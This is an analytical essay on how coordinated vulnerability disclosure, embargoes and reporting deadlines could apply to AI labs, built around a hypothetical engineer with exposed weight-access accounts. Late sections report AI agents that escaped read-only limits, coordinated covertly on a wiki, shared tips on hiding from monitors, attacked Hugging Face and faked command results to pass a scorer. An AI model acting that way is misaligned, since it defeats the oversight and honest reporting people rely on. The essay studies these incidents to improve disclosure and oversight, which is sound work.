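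Even with that help, models can miss many flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models received the right files for six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. The best model found two, and one found none. The kind of code seems to matter. In the AISLE test, most of the flaws that every model found were in web applications, and most of those that every model missed were in the low-level language C. These experiments show that AI can easily rediscover some flaws, but they don't give a new annual rate to compare with those from 2017.

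Real collisions have also occurred. According to Lbath and colleagues, in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. But Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on only 14 (1.3%), about the usual rate for all flaws.

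Studies disagree on whether attacks now come sooner after disclosure. VulnCheck found that half of first confirmed attacks come within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. Lbath and colleagues, using the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, found no noticeable change, and found that repairs take about as long as they used to. At the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Embargoes there last about as long as before, although many more people can now search the same code.

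### The argument over ending embargoes

In April 2026, open-source maintainers began arguing about embargoes on the oss-security mailing list. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that he was tempted to assume that if one person had found a flaw using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, anyone else could find it too. In that case, an embargo would achieve little.

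Lang (2026), who works at the software company Red Hat, replied in the same thread that independent groups using LLMs were already reporting the same flaws to his team during embargoes. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that the real danger was someone who found a flaw and didn't report it. If two honest researchers have found a flaw with a common tool, a criminal may have found it too. Tarreau (2026) wrote that "embargoes now play against security" and that he had started releasing fixes immediately, leaving unneeded details out of the public description of each change.

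Stanley also had practical reasons. His projects were receiving so many reports that handling them all in private led to accidental leaks. Developers were asking public AI services to help fix flaws that were supposed to be secret. If he made reports public immediately, more volunteers could help with the repairs.

Several of his colleagues still wanted to keep embargoes. They said that some AI companies promise business customers not to train models on their prompts. Even without such a promise, new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than the 90-day maximum embargo that Stanley's projects allow. They also said that LLMs were slow and expensive to use, so saying that others could find the same flaw was like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money.

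The argument about cost is the most important, but it is getting weaker. In the AISLE test, three cheap models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, although the test pointed them to the right places. Searching a whole program would cost more, but not necessarily more than a criminal would pay.

ROI AI (2026), a company that joined the thread, objected that public reports guide attackers to the flaw and put maintainers under time pressure. It said duplicate reports could show which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer thought duplicates might instead be a reason to abandon the embargo, since working in secret can delay the patch. Both may be right, because a flaw that is easy to rediscover but slow to fix is dangerous with or without an embargo.

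Stanley decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes. According to Lbath and colleagues, the Linux kernel's maintainers have gone further and now ask people to treat a bug found with an LLM as public.

Much of this debate depends on attackers having the same code as defenders. Nobody outside an AI lab can download its internal network and search it for flaws, so an embargo should protect a lab better than it protects an open-source project. Tarreau's approach of fixing flaws quietly and immediately also suits a lab, since outsiders usually can't see the repair.

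### Toxins that got past DNA screening

Sometimes a repair leaves part of the weakness open. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch customers who ask for the genes of dangerous proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could disguise such orders. They used freely available protein-design models to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins. Many of the variants would probably still work despite their altered sequences, and the screening tools could not reliably detect them.

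The Microsoft-led team treated this much like a software vulnerability. It told the makers of the screening tools and worked with them confidentially for about ten months on a fix. The updated software caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would be toxic.

The sensitive data and code stayed restricted after publication. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access have to explain who they are and what they plan to do, and experts review their requests. The restriction makes sense because the repaired tools still miss some variants and not every DNA company screens its orders, so a list of sequences that had passed screening could save an attacker a lot of work.

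Readers of the paper could learn that the weakness existed, roughly how the team found it and how well the repair worked, without seeing the sequences. An AI lab could use a similar arrangement for a jailbreak it can only partly fix. The arrangement would be harder to justify for the hypothetical engineer's exposed accounts, because a list of accounts that can no longer copy the weights is of little use to a thief.

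Someone outside the lab would also need to review requests for access. If the lab alone decided who could see the evidence about a jailbreak, it could keep calling the evidence dangerous to avoid embarrassment.

### How long an AI lab needs

Customers don't have to install a patch when a lab repairs its weight security, so the embargo has to last only as long as the repair. In the engineer's case, removing the permissions from several hundred accounts could take an afternoon, and checking the logs and looking for other copies of the weights could take perhaps some days. If the launch depends on a few of those accounts, the lab can leave them open and close the rest. The managers' plan to wait until after the launch adds weeks to the embargo without any repair work being done in that time.

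Other weaknesses take longer to fix. In 2024, RAND listed urgent measures that no leading lab had fully put in place, such as keeping all copies of the model weights on a few closely monitored systems and making them harder to copy through the interfaces staff use. RAND thought a lab that prioritized these measures could complete most of them within about a year.

The measures that RAND thought might take five years involve rebuilding much of the lab's infrastructure. They include completely isolated networks for training and research, special hardware that lets people use a model without releasing its weights, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so a slow enough connection would give the lab time to notice a theft.

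Cost can delay a fix as well as technical difficulty. Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that reaching SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this while its competitors did not would fall behind. Ladish had no detailed estimate behind the figure, but even a much smaller cost would give a lab a reason to put the work off. An embargo that lasts until the lab has fixed the weakness could then continue for as long as the lab prefers to spend the money on something else.

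The risk that someone else finds the flaw also grows over such a period, reaching about 26% after five years at Ablon and Bogart's annual rediscovery rate of 5.76%. Their rate comes from software that outsiders could examine, so it is only a rough guide to a lab's internal network, where staff are more likely than outsiders to find a flaw.

AI agents working inside the lab can also search for flaws. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment in July 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. Keeping a flaw secret from the staff wouldn't have stopped agents that could find one themselves. A written report could make their search easier. Someone on the staff could also find a badly protected report with an internal AI tool, as the engineer in the recorder case allegedly found executives' travel plans. During an embargo, the lab therefore needs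 to restrict the report to the people making the repair and keep it away from agents that don't need it.

Secrecy protects the weights as long as the weakness is unfixed, its details would help a thief, and people are working on the fix. If the fix will take years, the exact weaknesses may have to stay secret for years. But a capable state probably already assumes that AI labs have not reached SL5, so hiding that fact does little to stop it from stealing the weights. Hiding it mainly prevents the public and the lab's investors from asking when the work will be finished.

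After a repair, the lab may still have good reason to withhold some details, for example if another of its systems has the same fault. It has a much weaker security reason to hide that several hundred accounts once had access, or that managers knew and waited, because a thief can't use those facts to copy the weights. While the accounts remain open, however, even the managers' decision to wait is sensitive, because a thief could learn from it how long the opportunity will last. The engineer would have good reason to keep quiet for the few days a repair takes. If the managers leave the accounts open until after the launch, the engineer's silence still keeps the details from thieves, but it also reduces the pressure on the managers to fix the weakness.

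## How a publication date presses a company to act

The engineer's managers have an ordinary reason to leave several hundred accounts open until after the launch. Closing them now would take up staff time in the busiest weeks of the year, while most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, perhaps years later. As long as nobody else knows about the accounts, waiting does the managers almost no harm, but a disclosure deadline gives them a reason to close the accounts before the problem becomes public.

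### A model of the best deadline

How long should the deadline be? Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the choice facing a body like CERT/CC, which acts in the public interest and decides how long to protect a vendor from publication. A simplified version needs five symbols:

- *T* is the day of publication.
- *t* is the day on which the vendor releases a patch.
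- *C*(*t*) is what the patch costs the vendor. It falls as *t* gets later, because rushed work is expensive.
- *H*(*t*, *T*) is the harm to users up to the day of the patch. It builds up slowly while the flaw is secret and faster once it is public.
- *λ* is the share of that harm which the vendor bears itself, for example by losing customers.

The vendor picks the *t* that minimizes *C*(*t*) + *λH*(*t*, *T*). Society would do best with the *t* that minimizes *C*(*t*) + *H*(*t*, *T*). Since *λ* is less than 1, the vendor typically patches later than it should. The public body can't choose *t*, but it can bring *T* forward.

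Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day of secrecy does 1 unit of harm and each day between publication and patch does 4. The vendor bears a sixteenth of the harm, and a patch on day *t* costs it 2,500/*t* units. The total cost is lowest, at 100 units, if the vendor patches on day 50 and the flaw stays secret until then. A vendor that considers only its own costs would patch later.

| Publication date | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Harm to users | Total |
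|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 200 | 12.5 | 200 | 212.5 |
| Day 150 | Day 150 | 16.7 | 150 | 166.7 |
| Day 100 | Day 100 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Day 45 | Day 100 | 25 | 265 | 290 |
| At once | Day 100 | 25 | 400 | 425 |

With a date of day 100 or 150, the vendor patches on the last day. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in some versions of their model. A 45-day deadline is worse here than no deadline, because this vendor doesn't find it worthwhile to patch before day 100 even with the flaw public, so the early date only gives attackers 55 extra days. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better patch, although vendors often object that deadlines produce bad ones.

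An AI lab probably has a higher *λ* than most software vendors, because its weights are among its most valuable assets. But the managers who decide when to close the accounts may have a much lower *λ*, because they are accountable for the launch date, and a theft might never be discovered or might happen after they have changed jobs.

The more serious difference is in how the threat works. In the model, publication hurts the vendor only by hurting its users first. Publishing which accounts can copy a lab's weights could lead to a theft that nobody can undo, so the finder would be threatening to cause the harm that the deadline is meant to prevent. A date can also work through a penalty that doesn't help attackers, such as the board or a regulator learning that managers left a serious weakness open. In the example above, the vendor saves about 28 units by patching on day 200 instead of day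 50. A larger penalty for missing day 50 would make the vendor patch on day 50, which is better than the result of any publication date in the table.

### Forty-five days, ninety days or no date

Deadlines vary a lot. CERT/CC has used a 45-day deadline since 2000. Project Zero (2019) publishes its own rules in an FAQ, which it last updated in July 2025.

| Policy | Time to fix | What happens then |
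|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Publication, with exceptions |
| Project Zero, usual case | 90 days, or up to 104 if the vendor commits to a fix by then | Details 30 days after a fix made within the first 90 days, at day 120 for a fix in the extra time, or at day 90 with no fix in sight |
| Google, flaw already under attack | 7 days | Publication |
| OpenAI, flaws in others' software | No fixed time | Usually publication only with the vendor's consent |

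The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it, which a lab repairing its own network doesn't need.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that its researchers and AI systems find in other organisations' software, states that "we do not commit to strict publication timelines". The company explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expected its models to find more bugs and more complicated ones, which might take longer to fix well. Leaving the date open is considerate towards volunteers who maintain free software and are already struggling with the number of reports. But as AI bug-hunting grows, somebody else is more likely to find the flaw during the wait, which is a reason to shorten it.

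OpenAI may publish a flaw without the vendor's consent if attackers are using it, if the vendor has not acted "with appropriate diligence", or if the public interest requires it. Vendors therefore face some pressure, but they can't know when OpenAI will decide they have taken too long, and a busy manager can easily assume there is more time.

### Do vendors keep to the dates?

The best statistical evidence on how publication affects patching speed comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). Using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of patching each day would take 69 days to reach an even chance of having released a patch, while one with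 a 2.5% chance would take about 27.

That is a large effect, but it measures what vendors do once a flaw is public, and a deadline should make them act before then. Project Zero's record is more direct evidence. Its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the 90-day rule, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, and Project Zero published the other 95 without a patch.

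The 95.5% makes vendors look slightly faster than they were, because "in time" includes the extra 14 days that Project Zero introduced in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the extra time. Subtracting the flaws since February 2015 from the overall figures leaves 204 earlier ones, of which Project Zero published 35 (17%) unfixed. The share of flaws still open on day 90 therefore fell only from 17% to 15%, and most of the improvement since 2015 seems to come from the extra 14 days.

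Some vendors use nearly all the time they get, much as the model predicts. In Project Zero's list of flaws it reported in 2025, Microsoft's fixes for Windows took 75 to 103 days, against a limit of 104. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, which partly explains the delays. Adobe needed at most 66 days. Meta missed the deadline on one flaw, which took 148 days to fix, and Google missed its own deadline on three flaws in BigWave, a component of its Pixel phones, which took about 200 days each.

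This record doesn't prove that the deadline caused the faster fixes, since there is no comparison group and vendors became more serious about security over the same years for other reasons. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize the flaws it reports over those reported without a deadline. A deadline can therefore get one flaw fixed sooner without reducing the backlog. An AI lab's security team could have the same problem if it always dealt with the most insistent employee's warnings first.

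Still, I would be surprised if the effect were small, given how badly the earlier arrangement worked.

### Two days before the patch

The extra 14 days came out of a dispute with Microsoft. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw that let someone with a limited account take more control of the computer. The 90-day deadline had passed, but Microsoft had a fix ready and had asked Google to wait for its monthly release two days later. Chris Betz of Microsoft's security response centre complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha" at customers' expense. According to Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015), other critics pointed out that a patch can be complicated when the flaw lies deep in the code. Google added the grace period the following month.

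Microsoft was right about those two days. Publishing then could no longer speed up the patch, and it gave attackers a short head start. The only argument for it was that vendors take a deadline less seriously once they learn they can negotiate an extension. The grace period addresses both concerns because a vendor gets the extra time only if it commits to releasing a fix within it.

Project Zero also responds to the general charge that publishing unfixed flaws endangers users. It argues that its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. It adds that a patch tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. This defence is reasonable for most of its reports, but it fails for the engineer's accounts, because a thief would need only one employee's password and few other weaknesses would offer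 such an easy way to the weights.

By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadline in ten of about 2,100 cases. One covered Meltdown and Spectre, and four involved flaws in phone modems that an attacker could exploit over the internet.

### Reporting deadlines in AI law

Some AI laws now set dates too, although these apply to incidents and require a report to a government.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
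|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The company learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | The company learns of serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

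The EU figures come from a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) attributes limits of 15 and two days to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but that article requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and doesn't specify a number of days. The code sets the limits and reserves the two-day one for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

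None of these deadlines would apply to the engineer's accounts, because nothing has happened yet. Even if a thief copied a lab's weights, the lab might not have to file an incident report with California, because SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The EU code treats the copying of weights as a serious breach in itself. California does require the largest developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used in-house, by default every three months. SB 53 also requires monthly updates for an employee who reports a danger anonymously within the company.

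The EU Whistleblower Directive comes closer to a disclosure deadline. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The employee can also go straight to a public authority, which has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. If the authority takes no appropriate action in that time, the directive protects the employee who then goes public.

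An employee who has reported to managers and waited three months must therefore normally also go to an authority before publishing. The directive allows immediate publication in a few situations, such as an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", but an employee who relied on this would risk a court later deciding that the exception did not apply.

The engineer could use the directive only if the lab's conduct breached EU law and the job fell under a member state's rules. The AI Act requires companies that make the most capable models to secure those models adequately against cyberattacks, and several hundred unnecessary permissions might well breach that duty. But the engineer's model is unreleased, and the Act mainly covers models already on the EU market. Three months is also a long time to wait for a repair that should take an afternoon.

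### The German wiki

A 2026 case at OpenAI shows what can happen when a company has no publication date to meet. That spring, some of its AI agents were doing web searches as a test. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way round this and began leaving one another messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers. In more than 15,000 edits, they shared tips on cheating at their tasks and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

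Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, gives the sequence of events:

- 24 May: the agents first succeed in writing to DseWiki.
- 21–22 June: visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appear on the site, and the agents' activity stops.
- 9–13 July: other OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes a technical report on that attack, with no mention of the wiki.
- 31 August: OpenAI answers a letter from members of Congress, who had asked about similar cases, again without mentioning it.
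- 4 September: outside researchers and Reuters make the story public.

Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, who had no tip from inside the company, found the edits in late August by searching the open web for signs of stray agents, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

It is unclear how long OpenAI had known. The visits in June suggest that someone at the company noticed then and shut the agents down. Reuters reported only that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company did not explain the delay, but it said in the statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) that the industry had no clear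 standard for reporting such behaviour and that the company's own practices needed to expand.

OpenAI had a point about the standard. Constantin notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly count as either a security breach or serious harm. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report on the incident, but would not say when. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing American transparency laws would not have covered the incident.

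Assuming OpenAI learned of the agents' activity on 22 June, a rule requiring it to report within 15 days would have set a deadline of 7 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 45-day limit would have expired on 6 August, after the attack but before OpenAI's reply to Congress. Project Zero's 90-day limit suits software that takes months to repair, but it would have been no use here because it would have lasted until 20 September, when the story had already been in the news for more than two weeks.

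Von Arx seems too confident in doubting that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the earlier incident. If OpenAI did know in June, it already had what it needed to tighten its tests, so disclosure would have helped only if outsiders had forced it to act within about two weeks. Because OpenAI stayed silent, outsiders never got the chance to try. The silence also had little security value once the agents had stopped. OpenAI could have told the public that the agents had written to the site while withholding the trick that let them do it.

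Publicity led OpenAI to act quickly. Twelve days after the Reuters story, the company released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on other unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it.

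### A clock for the engineer

Seven days would be a reasonable deadline for fixing the exposed accounts. Removing the permissions takes an afternoon, and checking the logs and looking for other copies of the weights might take a few more days. Google's seven-day rule for flaws under attack is a fair comparison, because the engineer can't tell whether someone is already using one of the accounts.

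The clock should start when the lab receives a written report with enough detail to find the accounts. If it started only when managers agreed the problem was serious, they could delay it by prolonging the discussion. The engineer should send the report to the security team and to at least one person with no responsibility for the launch, so the managers can't later dispute the date.

The problem is fixed when the accounts can no longer copy the weights. A plan to remove the permissions doesn't count, nor does an email asking staff to be careful. Someone outside the launch team should test a sample of the accounts and find that none can copy the weights. The security team should also check whether anyone has already made a copy. Project Zero's deadline similarly keeps running until users can get the patch.

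The few accounts the launch depends on could justify an extension if the lab closes the rest within the seven days and watches the remaining ones closely. Project Zero's 14 days would be a sensible maximum, and the managers should have to name the date they will finish. A launch date alone shouldn't be enough. Somebody who isn't judged on the launch should decide, since the managers would otherwise be granting extensions to themselves.

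If day 7 passes without a fix or an extension, or day 21 passes without a fix, the report should go to someone who can overrule the managers, and then to someone outside the lab. The technical details should stay secret while the accounts are open. This threat is weaker than Project Zero's, but the engineer can carry it out without helping a thief, so the managers have more reason to believe it.

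### Is an employee's deadline a threat?

A manager may well take such a report as an ultimatum, so the company could see an employee who sets a date for going public as worse than one who simply leaks. OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Under a policy like that, an employee who promises to publish in 30 days has announced a breach of the rules and given the company time to prepare, for example by cutting off the employee's access.

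Project Zero's deadlines are threats, since it will publish a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed in time. Vendors tolerate the deadlines partly because they are impersonal. Every vendor, including Google, gets the same 90 days, and Project Zero gains nothing from a particular vendor by enforcing them. An engineer at an AI lab who asks only for a weakness to be fixed, and not for money or a promotion, is in a similar position. Threatening to tell the board or a regulator that the weakness is still open is also much easier to defend than threatening to publish it.

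OpenAI's terms for reporting vulnerabilities in other companies' software are an awkward precedent for a lab that rejects this kind of pressure. The company reserves the right to go public when it judges that a vendor isn't acting diligently. It can fairly reply that it owes those vendors no duty of confidentiality, whereas its employees have accepted one. That is a good reason to restrict what employees may publish, but it doesn't explain why the lab should have unlimited time to act.

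The objection is partly right. One engineer may misjudge a risk, and a lab where every employee could impose a personal deadline would spend its time on the complaints with the shortest deadlines. An individual also lacks Project Zero's record of 95 missed deadlines followed by publication, so managers may assume that the engineer is bluffing. Both problems are smaller if the lab or the law sets the dates in advance for everyone. Filing a report then starts the clock, and the engineer doesn't need to threaten anybody. But somebody other than the managers has to receive the report when the time runs out.

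## Who can receive a warning besides the company

In software, a finder who can't agree with the vendor can take the dispute to a coordinator. CERT/CC has been a coordinator since 1988, and its procedures are a good guide to what the engineer needs from whoever receives the report after the lab's deadline has passed.

### How CERT/CC settles a dispute

CERT/CC first checks whether the report describes a real vulnerability. Its staff ask the finder how to reproduce the flaw and can often try the steps themselves, since they can usually get a copy of the software. They then look for someone at the vendor who will deal with the flaw. A vendor that ignores an email from a stranger may answer CERT/CC because it has heard of the organisation. CERT/CC normally tells the vendor who found the flaw but withholds the name if the finder asks.

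If the two sides still disagree about when to publish, CERT/CC decides. Its default deadline is 45 days, but it can move the date, for example if attacks have begun. The vendor can add a statement to the notice, as Workhorse did, but can't stop its publication. CERT/CC can't order a repair, so the pressure on the vendor comes from knowing that the notice will appear.

A coordinator needs four things to do this well:

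- Technical skill, so that it can tell a serious flaw from a misunderstanding and the vendor can't brush the report aside as theoretical.
- Secure handling, because a collection of unfixed flaws is worth stealing.
- Independence from the vendor. CERT/CC has this, though it is less independent of the US government, since the Department of Defense sponsors its parent institute.
- Authority to publish without the vendor's consent.

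An insider's coordinator would also need access to the lab to check the warning. Without it, the coordinator has to trust the insider or ask the lab, and the lab's answer may come from the managers who decided to wait.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed a coordinator inside the US government, based loosely on the software model. The coordinator would collect compulsory and voluntary reports of AI capabilities that seriously threaten public safety or security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for a particular risk, and give them as much time as possible to respond before the public found out.

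In one worked example, tests before a model's release show that it is good at hacking. The government and the developer then use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. The developer can't secure every power station itself, which is a good reason to tell people outside the company.

An employee who thought a lab was understating its model's abilities could make good use of such a clearinghouse, which is designed to get information to people who can act on it. It would help the engineer less, because only the lab can close the accounts and the engineer has already told the lab. The engineer needs somebody to press the lab to act, and forwarding the report to several agencies would mostly increase the number of people who know about the accounts.

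O'Brien and colleagues also worried about vague definitions. If companies don't know exactly what to report, they may report too much to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator, or too little because they fear that legal protection won't cover a report. A channel for insiders would have similar trouble with complaints that a lab's security is generally weak, because the official reading them would have no obvious way to rank them.

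In the United States, O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen a reporting duty that President Biden had created by executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute so that more of the government could take part in testing models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025.

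### Officials who could take a report now

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October 2026, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. So far it has published only commitments agreed with the companies, and these include no channel for warnings from their staff.

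Law enforcement is more promising. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the start of October, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission had also begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. An office that is already investigating is more likely to understand why several hundred exposed accounts matter, and a subpoena can force a lab to hand over records that no volunteer could see.

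In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an online whistleblowing tool specifically for insiders. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and an encrypted inbox lets officials ask them further questions without learning who they are. The inbox is important for technical complaints because officials usually can't act on an anonymous letter that leaves out a necessary fact.

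The AI Office is also acquiring some of the expertise it needs. METR, which investigates AI agents for signs that their developers could lose control of them, says it has a contract to advise the office on how to assess that risk. But that expertise has little to do with permissions on an internal network, and the engineer's model is largely outside the Act because it is still unreleased. The tool would be much better suited to an insider with evidence about a released model.

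### When the state wants the flaw for itself

Governments also break into computers, so an official who learns of a weakness may prefer to leave it unfixed. America's National Security Agency kept a serious Windows flaw to itself for years and used it for spying. It told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but two months later criminals used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations.

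Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell software or network equipment there to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in their products within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not they have a fix. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might help Chinese state hackers stockpile unpatched flaws. It pointed to their growing use of such flaws, which is suggestive but doesn't show where any particular flaw came from.

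Finders in China have reason to take the ministry seriously, though. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and told the volunteers who maintain it, as a finder should under coordinated disclosure. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

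The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products containing software, requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. While the EU was still drafting the Act, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that governments would use the reports for surveillance, that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract thieves, and that researchers would become more reluctant to report flaws to manufacturers. They wanted the Act to ban the use of reports for surveillance and to start the reporting deadline only once a fix was available.

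The 24-hour rule is better justified than China's because it applies only when attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. Secrecy then protects users less, and a national security team may be able to warn other likely victims. The final law also lets the team that first receives a report delay passing it on if sharing would be dangerous. But each extra recipient adds some risk. If a report went to teams in all 27 member states and each had a 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%.

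These cases are mainly a reason for the engineer to give officials less detail. A government that wanted the lab's model could use a list of accounts as easily as a criminal could. An official who only wants the accounts closed doesn't need the list, because the lab already has it and the official can ask the lab whether it has closed them.

### Evaluators whom the lab invites in

Outside evaluators have access that officials usually lack. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they learned from about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning.

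Within four hours of the first message on their secret message board, the agents had found a general way to cheat on their hacking test. They thought the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. In more than 7% of the records, an agent deliberately made it look as though one command had run when another had. Only someone with the internal records could have discovered this, and OpenAI might have been slow to disclose it voluntarily.

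But OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. It restricted the work to the agents' behaviour, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repairs, which an employee who had warned OpenAI about poor monitoring would have wanted to know about.

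The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the two originally planned. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers. Because they had so much to read in so little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that Greenblatt estimates accounted for roughly 5% of the attack activity. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it supplied computing worth about $400,000 at its usual prices.

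METR's work at Anthropic is closer to what an insider needs. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the company's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They read an internal version of the report with examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm.

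Readers therefore learned that the monitoring had worse problems than they could see for themselves, but got no examples that might help someone evade it. This is a large part of what a coordinator could do for an insider. An evaluator could confirm that far too many accounts can copy a lab's weights, and publish that judgement after the lab fixes the problem, without naming any of the accounts.

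However, the review was short and based entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, so the reviewers had little chance of finding a weakness that the document didn't mention. Insiders and evaluators could help each other a lot, since an insider knows where to look and an evaluator can publish a credible opinion. Labs may not welcome the contact. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a fired researcher who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says that he and two colleagues mishandled sensitive information.

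### Who controls what evaluators publish

The terms have varied from one engagement to the next.

| Engagement | What the evaluators could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 1,300 records and some staff, over six days | The subject, the period and redactions |
| Anthropic, misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | A veto over publication and any redaction, neither of which it used |
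| Anthropic, review of risks from automated research, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redaction of non-public information |
| Anthropic, METR staff in its offices since October 2026 | Access much like an employee's | Some redactions, but no veto over the conclusions |

Even a veto that a company doesn't use can make a reviewer more cautious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, acknowledged that the need for good relations with them had affected its judgement calls about redactions and unflattering claims. Any evaluator who wanted to be invited back would face the same pressure.

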